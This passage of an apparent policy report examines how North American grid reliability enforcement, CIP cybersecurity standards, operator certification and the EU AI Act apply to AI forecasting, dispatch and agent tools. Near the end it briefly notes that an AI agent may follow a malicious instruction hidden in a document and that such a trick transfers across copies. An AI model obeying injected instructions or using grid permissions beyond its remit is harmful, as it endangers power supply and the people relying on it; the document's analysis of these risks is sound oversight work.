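The Regional Entity can resolve a minimal-risk breach as a "compliance exception", which carries no fine. Find, Fix, Track and Report, a second track without a fine, also covers some moderate-risk breaches. For more serious or repeated breaches, the Regional Entity usually negotiates a settlement. NERC files the settlement with FERC as a notice of penalty, and the penalty takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to review it.

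Two ratings in the standards guide the size of a penalty. Each requirement has a violation risk factor of lower, medium or high, which reflects how much harm breaking that requirement could do to the grid. The violation severity level, which runs from lower to severe, reflects how far the company fell short. NERC's original sanction guidelines combined the two to give a range of starting amounts:

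| Risk factor | Lower severity | Moderate severity | High severity | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | $1,000–3,000 | $2,000–7,500 | $3,000–15,000 | $5,000–25,000 |
| Medium | $2,000–30,000 | $4,000–100,000 | $6,000–200,000 | $10,000–335,000 |
| High | $4,000–125,000 | $8,000–300,000 | $12,000–625,000 | $20,000–1,000,000 |

FERC's *Order on Compliance Filings* (2021) recounts that in January 2020 FERC told NERC to modify the guidelines, so the table shows the method rather than current amounts. The ranges are wide because the penalty depends heavily on the circumstances. Repeat violations and attempts to hide a breach raise it, while self-reporting and cooperation lower it. Section 215 also requires a penalty to bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and to take account of the company's efforts to fix it.

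The maximum legal penalty is far higher than most entries in the table. *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* (2026), in the online federal rulebook eCFR, lists it as $1,584,648 per violation per day. In January 2025, FERC raised it from $1,544,521. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that FERC can't fine federal power agencies.

The case of Orange and Rockland Utilities, which serves customers north-west of New York City and, through a subsidiary, in northern New Jersey, shows how a fairly ordinary breach leads to a fine. The standard FAC-008 requires a company to rate its lines and transformers by a consistent written method. A line can carry only as much power as its weakest component allows, so a utility that overlooks a switch or a short length of conductor may set the limit too high. Operators and the dispatch program would then rely on the wrong limit.

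Orange and Rockland Utilities began an internal compliance review in the autumn of 2019 and found 17 facilities with ratings that didn't follow its own method. According to Certrec's *Orange and Rockland Utilities, Inc. (ORU) Assessed a Penalty of $102,000*, the utility had failed to consider every component, its documentation was incomplete and its staff had no formal training in the task. It reported itself to the Regional Entity for the Northeast and corrected the ratings, lowering some and raising others. The requirement has a medium risk factor, and the severity level depends on the share of the company's facilities with wrong ratings. The $102,000 penalty was about 6% of the maximum for one violation on one day.

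The largest penalties on the public record are much bigger, and two of the three followed blackouts. Florida Power & Light agreed to a $25 million penalty in 2009, including $5 million for reliability improvements. In February 2008 one of its engineers had switched off both the main and the backup protection on equipment he was examining, and the fault that followed interrupted about 3,650 megawatts of demand. The Imperial Irrigation District in California agreed to a $12 million penalty in 2014 over its part in the 2011 south-western blackout, $9 million of which went into improving its own system. In 2019 NERC filed a $10 million penalty against an unnamed company, which news organisations identified as Duke Energy, for 127 CIP violations. NERC rated only 13 of the violations as serious, and the penalty averaged roughly $79,000 per violation.

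A $102,000 penalty is unlikely to deter a utility by itself. Companies must also pay for the repairs and staff time and answer to their boards and state regulators, which probably matters more in many cases.

### How most violations end

Cybersecurity accounts for most of the violations. According to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026), five CIP standards produced more than 800 noncompliances in 2025. PRC-005, the standard on maintaining relays and other protection equipment, had the most outside the CIP family, with 89. Many CIP requirements apply to each device or each employee, which creates far more chances to break them, so utilities aren't necessarily nine times worse at cybersecurity than at maintaining relays.

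NERC also cut its backlog of unresolved violations by nearly 50% in 2025. Between October 2022 and September 2023, it posted 888 compliance exceptions and 173 Find, Fix, Track and Report cases. These were minor cases, and none carried a fine.

NERC and FERC staff reviewed 62 of the cases, including 30 of the compliance exceptions, to check whether Regional Entities were treating serious breaches as minor. They agreed with the risk rating in every case and found that the companies had fixed all the problems, according to the report McMillan quotes. This is decent evidence against widespread leniency, but the sample was small. If Regional Entities had mishandled 80 of the 888 compliance exceptions, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them about 6% of the time. The review also covered only cases that Regional Entities already knew about, so it doesn't measure how many breaches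 went undetected.

### FERC's own cybersecurity audits

FERC has also run its own CIP audits every year since fiscal year 2016, with help from NERC and Regional Entity staff. It audits only "several" companies a year and publishes the lessons without naming them. In 2024 and the two years since, FERC has broadly found that most of the companies' protections met the requirements, but that potential violations and security risks remained.

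FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) found that some companies had underestimated how much generation they controlled. A control centre that can operate 1,500 megawatts or more within one interconnection must meet stricter requirements, because an attacker who took it over could shut down all those plants at once. Some companies left out small generators on local distribution networks. Auditors had found more than 500 such generators under company control, with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes.

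Other companies hired contractors to do compliance work and didn't check it. One paid a contractor to keep its firewall rules up to date, but the contractor never finished the work, and the firewall kept allowing connections it should have blocked. Another relied on a vendor to test its door-access system every two years, and the vendor missed the deadline. Under NERC's rules, the registered entity remains solely responsible in such cases.

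FERC released the 2026 findings on October 13. According to a consultant's summary, Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, new solar, wind or battery plants had started commercial operation before their owners registered them or worked out which CIP requirements applied. One plant had run above the size threshold for more than a year. Auditors also found affiliates and outside firms controlling several companies' plants from one place, while each company classed itself as low impact based only on its own plants. The third and last lesson was about access through AI tools.

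In both years, companies had often misjudged which systems the rules covered, or how strictly. This is a more basic failure than missing a deadline, because a company that doesn't recognise a system as covered won't apply the required protections or keep evidence about it. FERC's 2025 report cites a lesson from its 2017 audits on counting generation towards the 1,500-megawatt threshold, so eight years of published advice had not eliminated that mistake, though different companies may have made it each time.

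### Do audits make the grid more reliable?

The most encouraging outcome data concern power plants in cold weather. After a freeze in February 2011 cut off power to customers in Texas, FERC and NERC recommended better winter preparation but didn't require it. Many plants failed from the same causes in February 2021. The first mandatory cold-weather standards took effect in April 2023, and unplanned outages fell sharply during the storms of winter 2025–26, according to *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026). FERC and NERC said planned blackouts were avoided in early 2026 largely because of better preparation and power transfers between regions.

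The timing fits the view that mandatory rules work better than advice. It is much weaker evidence about audits, because a company might follow a new standard with or without an auditor. Other incentives also changed. Texas passed its own winter-preparation law in mid-2021 and then began inspecting plants. PJM charged generators about $1.8 billion, more than 70 times the largest reliability penalty on record, for failing to perform during a storm in December 2022, though a settlement later reduced the sum. Storms also differ in length and severity, so one good winter could be partly luck. *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain* (Walton, 2026) quotes NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, as saying in November 2026 that the grid "continues to face serious reliability risks during the winter period".

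Violation counts can't settle the question either. WECC reported in May 2026 that self-reports on CIP standards had risen by 50% in four years, with more problems in software patching and physical security. This could mean that security got worse, that companies got better at finding mistakes, or that new versions of the standards created new ways to fail. WECC lists internal controls and new standards among the causes. If NERC treats both a rise in self-reports and a fall in violations as good signs, no trend in the counts could be evidence against the programme.

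FERC sought better measures in December 2024, when it ordered NERC to submit metrics on its standards development and compliance programme. The *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025) describes these metrics. They can show whether the programme runs efficiently, but an efficient programme could still have little effect on outages. NERC's 2026 review of grid performance recommends developing specific, measurable reliability indicators for generators, according to the American Public Power Association.

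A better test would compare each company's equipment failures and security problems in the years before and after an audit. Audits happen at different times for different companies, so industry-wide changes would partly cancel out. The comparison would still be complicated because Regional Entities audit riskier companies more often. NERC and FERC have much of the data for such a study, but outsiders don't.

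Many people in the industry complain that audits reward paperwork. A utility can spend hours proving that it did a harmless task on time, and a careful record of a bad decision can satisfy an auditor. FERC's findings give the complaint some support. The company with the neglected firewall had a contract for the work the standard required, so an auditor who checked only the contract would have found nothing wrong. In the Orange and Rockland case, the company's own review found the incorrect ratings.

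Yet FERC's auditors did discover the firewall problem, and the prospect of an audit may be one reason utilities review themselves at all. Records are also useful after a failure, when engineers need to know what the settings were and who changed them. NERC has responded to the complaint by spending less time on minor breaches and more on internal controls. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP February 2026 Update Letter* (2026) links to a new guide on these controls, issued by the Regional Entities. A company with software that warns staff a month before a relay test is due will probably miss fewer tests than one that only has a neat file of past results. The shift seems right, although reviewers can turn internal controls into another set of documents to collect.

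Complete confidentiality is harder to defend. NERC used to publish CIP penalties with the company's name and some details removed. Since September 2020, NERC and FERC have kept the entire filings secret. Critics such as Michael Mabee, a grid security campaigner, argue that customers and investors have a right to know which utilities break the rules, and that publicity would push companies to improve. FERC and NERC reply that a list of a utility's weaknesses would help attackers.

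The argument for secrecy is convincing for flaws that are still open, and sometimes for closed ones, since a description of an old flaw can reveal how a network is built. It is less convincing as a reason to withhold the size of a fine or the number of violations several years after the company has fixed them. Secrecy also slows learning. If an AI tool caused a CIP violation at one utility, others using the same tool might hear of it only a year later, through an anonymous lesson in a report.

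### What an audit can establish

An auditor with good records can establish that a relay had particular settings on a given day, that a technician tested it, that a qualified operator was on shift and that a manager approved a software change before staff installed it. With an AI system, an auditor could check which version of a model was running, what tests it had passed, what it recommended and whether the operator followed the recommendation. The company would have to have saved this information at the time, which Wilden's expert thought most utilities would be unable to do.

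Predicting future behaviour from this evidence requires further assumptions. A relay should respond to the same fault in the same way next year if its hardware works and nobody changes its settings, so a past test remains informative under those conditions. But the test covers only the conditions that the technician tried. FirstEnergy's alarm program would have looked fine to an auditor on August 13, 2003, the day before it failed and contributed to the Northeast blackout.

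The assumptions are less likely to hold for a trained model. If the company retrains it after the audit, the auditor's evidence describes the old version. If the company doesn't retrain it, the grid still changes as new data centres and batteries connect, and the model may face conditions unlike any in its training data. An auditor who comes every three years can't check every update to a model that changes monthly, but can examine how the company decides on updates, who can stop one and whether staff have followed that process.

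## What it would mean to certify an AI system

Certification is a decision, usually made in advance, that something is fit for a purpose, whereas an audit examines what a company has already done. The grid industry already certifies companies, control room operators and equipment, and the European Union has rules for assessing some AI systems used in electricity supply. These checks differ widely in what they cover and who carries them out, so a vendor's claim that its AI is "certified" means little unless the vendor says which check it passed.

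| Check | Who decides | Evidence | When | How long it lasts | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certification of a company | NERC and the Regional Entity | Review of staff, procedures and tools | Before the company takes on the role | No fixed term, but major changes can trigger a review | The company gives up the role or a later review goes against it |
| Certification of an operator | NERC | An exam, then continuing education | Before the operator works unsupervised | Until the certificate's expiry date | It lapses or NERC revokes it |
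| Type test of equipment | The manufacturer or a laboratory, then the buyer | Tests on sample units | Before purchase | As long as the design stays the same | The design changes |
| Compliance audit | The Regional Entity | Records, interviews and inspections | After the event | Covers a past period only | There is no approval to lose |
| EU assessment of high-risk AI in electricity supply | The AI system's provider | The provider's own documents and tests | Before sale or use | Until a substantial modification | Authorities can order corrections or a withdrawal |

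### Companies

NERC certifies companies in three roles: reliability coordinator, balancing authority and transmission operator. Under Section 500 of its Rules of Procedure, a company needs this certification before it starts work in the role. A review team examines whether the company has the people, procedures and tools to do the job.

A major change can trigger another review. *Organization Certification*, a page from MRO, the Regional Entity for much of the central United States, lists the most common triggers: a new control centre location, a change in the area the company runs, and the replacement of its SCADA or energy management system (the control room software that usually includes the state estimator and contingency analysis).

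This review is probably the closest NERC comes to checking control room software before a company relies on it. But the reviewers judge whether one company can run its part of the grid with the new system, so a second utility that buys the same product goes through its own review. Separate reviews make sense for AI, because a model could be safe in a control room where the staff know how to check its output and dangerous in one where they don't.

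The weak point in certification is what triggers a review. A utility that replaces its whole energy management system can expect one, but a utility that accepts an AI module in a routine vendor update might not get one, even if the module strongly influences dispatch. Companies that only own or operate power plants don't need certification, so it wouldn't cover an AI controller at a solar plant either.

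### Operators

The rules for people are stricter. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* standard (PER-003-2) requires companies in the same three roles to staff their real-time operating positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. A reliability coordinator's operators need the Reliability Operator certificate, which covers eight areas of competency, including voltage, protection and emergency operations. Transmission operators and balancing authorities can use operators with narrower certificates.

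A company has to keep a list of these positions, the certificate details of everyone who works in them, and evidence of who was on shift. The requirement has a high risk factor and every violation of it is rated severe, a combination that carries the largest fines in NERC's original penalty table.

NERC's exam tests what an operator knows, but passing it isn't enough to make someone a competent operator. The employer also has to check whether the operator can do the job in a particular control room. In 2010 FERC approved a separate standard that makes employers train their operators, verify that each one can perform the required tasks and provide emergency training. The later version, NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, requires a systematic approach to designing that training.

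### Equipment

Manufacturers test relays and circuit breakers against standards from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In a type test, the manufacturer or an independent laboratory exposes a few units of a new design to conditions such as heat, vibration, electrical surges and radio interference. Other tests check how accurately and quickly a relay responds to simulated faults. NERC doesn't approve the equipment, but utilities usually ask for the test results when they buy it.

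A type test assumes that other units of the same design will behave like the samples. This assumption is in one respect safer for AI than for relays, because copies of a model file are identical, while relays of the same design vary slightly. But identical copies also share every mistake, as the inverters did during the Blue Cut fire, when they all used a faulty frequency calculation.

The bigger difficulty is that a type test covers a fixed design and a limited set of conditions. A relay responds to a few measured quantities, so engineers can test it across most of their range. A trained model may have hundreds of inputs, and a language model can receive almost any text. Retraining a model also effectively creates a new design, even if the product keeps its name.

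### Does NERC approve software?

NERC has no programme for certifying software or other products. The *Rules of Procedure of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2009) had one section on certifying organisations and another on certifying personnel. The nearest thing to approval of a particular controller is the review that a remedial action scheme goes through before its owner switches it on, but that review covers only one scheme in one place. A NERC programme for certifying software would probably require new rules and FERC's consent. For example, FERC had to approve changes to the section on organisations in 2021.

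NERC's dealings with suppliers fit this division of responsibility. NERC (2019) wrote to vendors about the new supply chain standards to start a discussion about how utilities and vendors could manage security risks together. NERC's *Security Guideline for the Electricity Sector Supply Chain* advises that a vendor who cites a security certification should have to back it up with evidence, such as an audit report. It leaves the utility to decide whether that evidence is good enough.

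Some vendors have nevertheless advertised their products as "NERC CIP Certified". Alrich (2016), in *What Products are Compliant with NERC CIP?*, argued that even "NERC CIP compliant" was a mistake, because the CIP standards govern what a company does with its systems and don't require products to have particular features. The rule on logging, for instance, didn't force a company to replace a device that couldn't keep logs.

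Alrich acknowledged one way the requirements indirectly influenced products. Some applied only "where technically feasible", and a utility whose device couldn't meet them had to apply for an exception and keep the paperwork up to date. The extra work gave utilities a reason to buy better equipment. A rule on AI could create a similar incentive, for example by requiring extra monitoring of any model that can't save the inputs behind each decision.

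Private certification fills part of the gap. The certification scheme ISASecure promotes ISA/IEC 62443-4-1, a standard for how suppliers develop secure software, and argues that a certificate can replace some of a utility's own checks under the supply chain standards. ISASecure stands to benefit if utilities accept this argument, but guidance from the North American Transmission Forum (NATF), an association of transmission companies, also lets utilities use independent assessments of their vendors.

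Such a certificate could be useful for an AI product, since it would show that the developer controls access to its code and fixes security flaws. It would provide very little evidence about whether the product makes good decisions, because a dispatch model that is almost impossible to hack could still overload a line.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union regulates the supplier much more directly. Its AI Act puts most of the duties for a high-risk system on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A utility that builds a model for its own control room can be a provider too.

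In the electricity sector, an AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it to be a safety component in the management and operation of the supply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure can endanger them. Systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or the non-safety side of performance optimisation don't count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

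The boundary of the high-risk category is still unclear in practice. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on draft guidelines, places demand forecasting outside the category. It treats software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if the software supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdowns, but not if it detects anomalies for a human operator to check. These two cases are hard to tell apart, since an operator who checks an anomaly is normally deciding what to do about it.

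Another of the Commission's examples is even less convincing. It excludes a system that warns the control room about impending outages, arguing in part that a false warning wouldn't cause an outage. A missing warning is more dangerous, as FirstEnergy's operators found in 2003. The Commission reasonably points out that a warning system may be only one of several safeguards, but operators can come to depend on a tool that its designers meant as an extra.

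The European Commission issued its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) in May, before the July amendments were published. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), nevertheless expects market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, to use them as a benchmark.

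A provider of a high-risk AI system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, make human oversight possible and keep detailed technical documentation. The documentation must describe the system's purpose, design, training data, test results and known limitations. The provider also needs a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the AI system after it goes on sale.

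No outside body checks any of this before an electricity system goes into use. Under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, providers in this category assess themselves through "internal control". According to Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. Among the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric systems can require an independent assessor, called a notified body. AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws follows separate rules, which sometimes involve a notified body.

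Self-assessment still has some value. An engineer who has to write down a model's known failures may decide to fix them, and authorities can demand the documents later and impose penalties. NERC's system relies on self-reporting too. But the EU's CE mark on a grid AI product doesn't prove that an independent expert tested it.

The main duties for high-risk AI in electricity supply will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of the originally planned August 2, 2026. For AI covered by EU product safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028. A major reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, more than six years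 before these duties will apply. By comparison, a typical NERC standard takes two to three years.

Existing systems also get a large exemption. If a vendor lawfully sells the first unit of a grid controller in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares companies from reassessing equipment that already works, but it also gives vendors a reason to release products early and then delay improvements, perhaps including safety improvements.

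### A forecaster, a dispatch model and an agent

NERC wouldn't certify a model that forecasts demand, and the model would be unlikely to trigger a review of the company. The EU's draft examples also exclude it. This is defensible because forecasts are easy to check against what happened. A model that makes one forecast every five minutes makes more than 100,000 a year, so staff would soon notice if it did badly on ordinary days. They would learn much less about how it performs in rare conditions, such as the Texas freeze of February 2021, when a wrong forecast would do the most damage. The Commission also excludes a tool that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand. It accepts that the tool's failure could affect grid stability, but sees no direct link between the tool and the harm.

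A model that sets the output of generators is a harder case. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, lists economic dispatch as a possible AI application. If a balancing authority adopted such a model today, the company and the operator on shift would be certified, but the model would not. NERC might review the company if the model was installed as part of a new energy management system.

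None of the Commission's electricity examples covers this case. A provider could describe the model's purpose as saving fuel, which sounds like performance optimisation. But under the amended Act, a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. Whether the model counts should therefore depend on what checks its output before it reaches the power plants. If conventional software rejects any output that would overload a line or leave too little reserve, the provider can argue that a failure would only waste money. That argument is much weaker if the model's instructions go straight to the plants.

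An AI agent that can open a circuit breaker could black out a town with one wrong command, so it would very probably be high-risk under the same definition. The amendments created a code for notified bodies that assess "Agentic AI", but the provider of an agent used only in electricity supply could still assess it internally instead of going to one of these bodies.

It is also less clear what a certificate would cover. The agent's behaviour depends on the language model, its written instructions, the software tools it can use and the breakers it has permission to operate. A test of the language model alone would miss most of this. A utility could make a harmless agent dangerous by giving it one more permission, without changing the model. A useful certificate would have to cover the whole system, including the limits that conventional software places on the agent.

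### Could an AI pass the operator exam?

A language model could probably pass the NERC exam, which consists of multiple-choice questions about how to run the grid. The best models do well on much harder tests. NERC couldn't certify a model under its current rules, which define a system operator as an individual at a control centre, but a vendor could still advertise the score.

A pass would show that the model could answer questions like those in the exam. It suggests more about a person, because someone who has learned why voltage collapses can usually also read a voltage display and realise that a worried phone call from a neighbouring utility matters. The employer also has to check these practical skills anyway. Knowledge and practical skill are less reliably linked in a language model, which might explain voltage collapse perfectly and then misread a table of live measurements or name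 a breaker that doesn't exist. The model might also have seen practice questions during training.

People also make different mistakes from one another. Suppose operators in three neighbouring control rooms each have a 5% chance of mishandling a rare emergency. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three get it wrong is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If all three rooms instead rely on the same model, with the same 5% error rate, and it receives the same inputs in each room, the chance could be as high as one in 20. Real operators take similar courses and use similar tools, so their errors aren't fully independent, but copies of one model have far more in common. The exam was designed to test one person at a time, so it can't measure this risk.

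The employer's half of the process would be more informative, because a utility could put an agent through the same simulated emergencies it uses to train its operators and see whether the agent takes the right action in time. Good performance would still be evidence only about that version of the agent, with the tools and permissions it had in the test.

PER-003 lets people without a certificate perform an operator's reliability tasks if a certified operator at that position directly supervises them and has ultimate responsibility for the work. Treating an AI agent as a supervised trainee works best when the supervisor knows more than the agent and has time to step in. NERC's 2024 comments describe nearly the opposite arrangement, in which AI tools let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. The supervisor could then know less than the AI, and neither the operator's certificate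 nor the AI's exam score would show how well the two work together.

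## Which AI systems the cybersecurity standards cover

The CIP standards don't mention AI. Whether they apply to an AI tool depends mostly on how much harm the computer running it could do to the grid within 15 minutes. They clearly cover a computer that operates major circuit breakers, whatever software it runs. They may not cover one that only recommends which breakers to open, even if the operator always follows the recommendation.

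### The fifteen-minute test

CIP-002 requires companies to identify the systems that the other CIP standards protect. The basic unit is the BES Cyber Asset, which FERC's 2025 audit report defines using NERC's glossary of July 2025. A Cyber Asset is a programmable electronic device, including its hardware, software and data. It is a BES Cyber Asset if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm a facility, system or piece of equipment "within 15 minutes of its required operation, misoperation, or non-operation", and if losing the affected equipment when needed would affect the reliable operation of the BES. Companies must ignore redundancy in that equipment, so they can't leave out a device on the grounds that a spare line would take over.

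A BES Cyber System is one or more of these assets that the company groups together because they perform a reliability task. For example, a utility might treat all its SCADA servers as one system.

The 15 minutes start when the device fails to do its job or does it wrongly, not when an attacker breaks in. A relay could contain malicious code for a year before a fault occurred and still meet the definition, because its failure to trip would cause harm almost at once. Software that schedules next month's maintenance normally wouldn't meet it, because people have time to notice a mistake.

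In March 2026, FERC approved the virtualisation standards along with CIP-002-8, which comes with a new definition of "control center". The virtualisation changes extend the definition of a BES Cyber Asset to virtual machines but keep the fifteen-minute test. Companies have until 2028 to comply with the virtualisation changes, so the 2025 wording is still in force.

The definition applies to devices, and a model counts only as part of the device it runs on. Two utilities could run identical copies of a model, one on a server that sends commands to large power plants and the other on an analyst's laptop, and only the server would be a BES Cyber Asset. The definition also covers misuse. Suppose a utility tells an AI agent only to give advice but leaves it with an account that can open breakers. An attacker who took over the agent could open them in seconds, so the computer running the agent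 would meet the definition regardless of the agent's instructions.

Even when the CIP standards apply, they deal with security, such as who has access to a system and whether its software is up to date. They don't require anyone to check that a model makes good decisions.

### High, medium and low impact

Under CIP-002, a company rates its BES Cyber Systems by the harm they could cause. The table gives the main criteria.

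| Rating | Typical systems | What the CIP standards require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Control centres of reliability coordinators, and of balancing authorities with at least 3,000 MW of generation | The full set of protections |
| Medium | Systems that could take out 1,500 MW at one plant site, substations at 500 kV or above, control centres that operate at least 1,500 MW of generation | Most of the same protections, with some exceptions |
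| Low | All other BES Cyber Systems | A shorter list of basic protections in CIP-003 |

Most solar, wind and battery plants become part of the BES when they add up to more than 75 megavolt-amperes at a shared connection point of 100 kilovolts or above, according to Ampyx Cyber. An AI controller at a 100-megawatt solar plant would usually be a low-impact system. Its owner wouldn't have to keep an itemised list of low-impact systems or run background checks on the people who can alter the controller. A controller at a 20-megawatt plant would usually be outside the CIP standards.

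### The argument that advisory AI is exempt

Alrich sets out the case for exempting advisory AI in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, published in February 2026. He thinks that AI agents should never control grid systems, but sees no CIP problem if a language model advises an authorised person who then acts on the advice. The argument has these steps:

1. The CIP requirements apply to a system only if it could harm the BES within 15 minutes.
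2. A language model in advisory use can't operate any equipment.
3. An authorised person reads its advice and decides whether to act.
4. Any effect on the grid therefore comes from the person's action.
5. The model itself has no effect within 15 minutes, so none of the CIP requirements apply to it.

The CIP standards also cover some devices because of the network they are on. A "Protected Cyber Asset" is a device on the same protected network as a BES Cyber System, and it takes the rating of the highest-rated BES Cyber System on that network. If a utility installed an advisory tool on a server inside its control centre's protected network, many of the CIP requirements would apply to that server even if the tool could do no harm. To avoid those requirements, the utility would have to run the tool on a separate network and send it a copy of the data.

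The bigger problem is the assumption that a tool has no effect if a person makes the decision. The definition doesn't require a device to cause harm directly. Alarm displays and contingency analysis have always influenced the grid mainly through operators, yet NERC's guidance on CIP-002 lists both among the functions that BES Cyber Systems support. If a human decision were enough for an exemption, much of the conventional software in a control room would be exempt too.

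There are still good reasons to draw the line near where Alrich does. Operators use weather websites and take phone calls from neighbouring utilities. Either could mislead them into a bad decision within 15 minutes, but it would be absurd to regulate every source of information as if it were a relay. It is also much easier for an auditor to check which equipment a computer can control than how far operators trust its advice.

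### When advice can cause harm within 15 minutes

Suppose a line is overloaded and an AI tool recommends a switching action that would make the overload worse. The operator approves it within a minute, needing only a click, and the line trips three minutes later. The tool's mistake has affected the grid well within the time limit.

The protection an operator provides depends on how many bad recommendations they reject. If 1% of the tool's recommendations are harmful and the operator catches nine out of ten of those, one recommendation in 1,000 does harm. If the operator accepts everything, one in 100 does, the same as if the tool controlled the equipment itself. Under Alrich's argument, the tool is exempt in both cases. Alrich recognises the risk of blind trust, but says that operators that naive would be a much bigger problem for the industry. This seems to dismiss the risk too quickly,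 since even well-trained people can rely too heavily on automation that is usually right.

A utility can also remove the human approval step without installing new software. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* (2026) lists human approval points among the settings that determine whether an AI tool's output stays advisory or becomes an action on the grid. If a utility turned on automatic approval for routine actions, it would turn an advisory tool into a controller, and it should then reconsider how it classified the tool under CIP-002.

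A demand forecast may reach the dispatch program without human review. If a model underestimates demand in the next five minutes by 1,000 megawatts, and the program uses the forecast unchanged, it will schedule too little generation. The shortfall would appear within about ten minutes. Automatic generation control and reserve plants would normally make up for it, so a utility could argue that the error does no harm. But if reserves count as redundant equipment, the rule against counting redundancy may undermine this argument.

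Operators would usually have hours to correct an error in a day-ahead forecast. ERCOT's forecasts of battery charge and flexible demand, which staff view in an internal analysis tool, are also easier to treat as advisory. A five-minute forecast that feeds straight into dispatch is harder to exempt, because the argument for exemption assumes that a person decides what to do with the output.

An alarm filter can do harm by hiding an alarm that the operator needs to see. The operator can't catch this mistake by reviewing the filter's output, as they could with a bad recommendation. The definition covers this kind of failure because it includes "non-operation".

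The 2003 blackout shows how such a failure can fall within the time limit. The second of FirstEnergy's three 345-kilovolt lines tripped at 3:32 p.m. and the third at 3:41. A working alarm program would have given operators nine minutes' warning before the third line tripped. They might not have saved the line in that time, but it is reasonable to say that a failed alarm can contribute to harm within 15 minutes. An AI filter that hid the same alarm would leave operators just as uninformed.

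A sensible way to classify an alarm filter would be by what operators see when it is wrong. The filter only supplements the alarm system if the full list of alarms stays on a nearby screen that operators use, but the utility should treat it as part of that system if it replaces the list.

Alrich's argument works well for a chatbot that answers questions about manuals on a separate computer. But it would also exempt filters and five-minute forecasting tools that could cause the kind of harm the definition describes. The company first decides whether a tool is covered. CIP-002 requires it to identify its high- and medium-impact systems but not to list the tools it left out, so an auditor might never learn that an exempt AI tool existed.

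### What FERC's auditors found in 2026

Some AI tools are already inside the networks that the CIP standards protect. One of the three lessons in FERC's October 2026 audit report was about access to BES Cyber Systems, and to sensitive information about them, through what FERC called "super intelligence" tools. FERC's examples were ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Ampyx Cyber.

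Auditors found that companies were increasingly embedding these tools in their CIP networks. Companies generally had controls on the tools but varied in how they managed the tools' access. The audits covered several companies, which isn't enough to tell how common the tools are across the industry. The three examples are general-purpose assistants, and the finding is about access, so it isn't evidence that language models were controlling grid equipment.

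FERC connected the lesson to three requirements of CIP-004, the standard on personnel and training:

- **R4** requires a company to authorise access according to need. The company must check each quarter that everyone with access has an authorisation record, and review people's privileges at least every 15 months.
- **R5** requires it to remove access when someone leaves or changes jobs. After a departure, it has 24 hours to end the person's physical and remote access.
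- **R6** applies similar rules to BES Cyber System Information, meaning information that someone could use to break into a BES Cyber System or threaten its security.

These requirements apply to high-impact systems and many medium-impact ones. They matter for an AI office assistant because it can often search everything its user has permission to open. If an engineer still has access to old network diagrams that the job no longer requires, the assistant might find them and include them in a summary for a colleague. An engineer who pastes a diagram into a public chatbot might also give an outside company access to it.

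The definition of protected information leaves out pieces that pose no threat by themselves, such as a device name or a network address without context. That exclusion made more sense when collecting such pieces took a person days. An AI tool that can search thousands of documents might assemble them into a useful map of a control network in minutes. A company might therefore need to restrict what a tool can combine, as well as which files it can open.

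FERC's advice to companies also drew on four other standards. CIP-005 covers the boundaries of protected networks and remote access to them. CIP-007 covers software patches, malicious code, passwords and logs. CIP-011 covers the protection of sensitive information, and CIP-013 covers risks from suppliers. Recommendations in FERC's audit reports that go beyond the standards are voluntary, and the 2026 report created no new requirement for AI. A company that ignored the voluntary recommendations would still have to show that anyone who gained access through a tool had permission.

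### Why background checks don't work for agents

CIP-004 also has requirements that FERC didn't cite in its AI lesson. Before a person gets access to a medium- or high-impact system, the company normally has to train them, confirm their identity and check their criminal record for the previous seven years. It must repeat the training at least every 15 months and the background check at least every seven years. Alrich reports that some well-known people in grid security were discussing how to expand the CIP standards to allow AI. He understood them to be suggesting that an AI agent could receive access as though it had passed these checks, an idea he strongly opposes.

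The background checks in CIP-004 don't carry over to AI agents. A criminal record is useful because it describes the past behaviour of the person who will have access, and because that person can lose a job or go to prison for causing damage. An AI agent has no criminal record and nothing comparable to lose. One agent can also run as hundreds of copies at once, while CIP-004 assumes that each authorisation belongs to one individual.

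Security training has similar limits for AI agents. An employee who learns to recognise a suspicious email will probably remember the lesson next month, but an agent might answer every question in the course correctly and still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a document. Attackers fool people too, but a trick that works on one copy of an agent is likely to work on the others.

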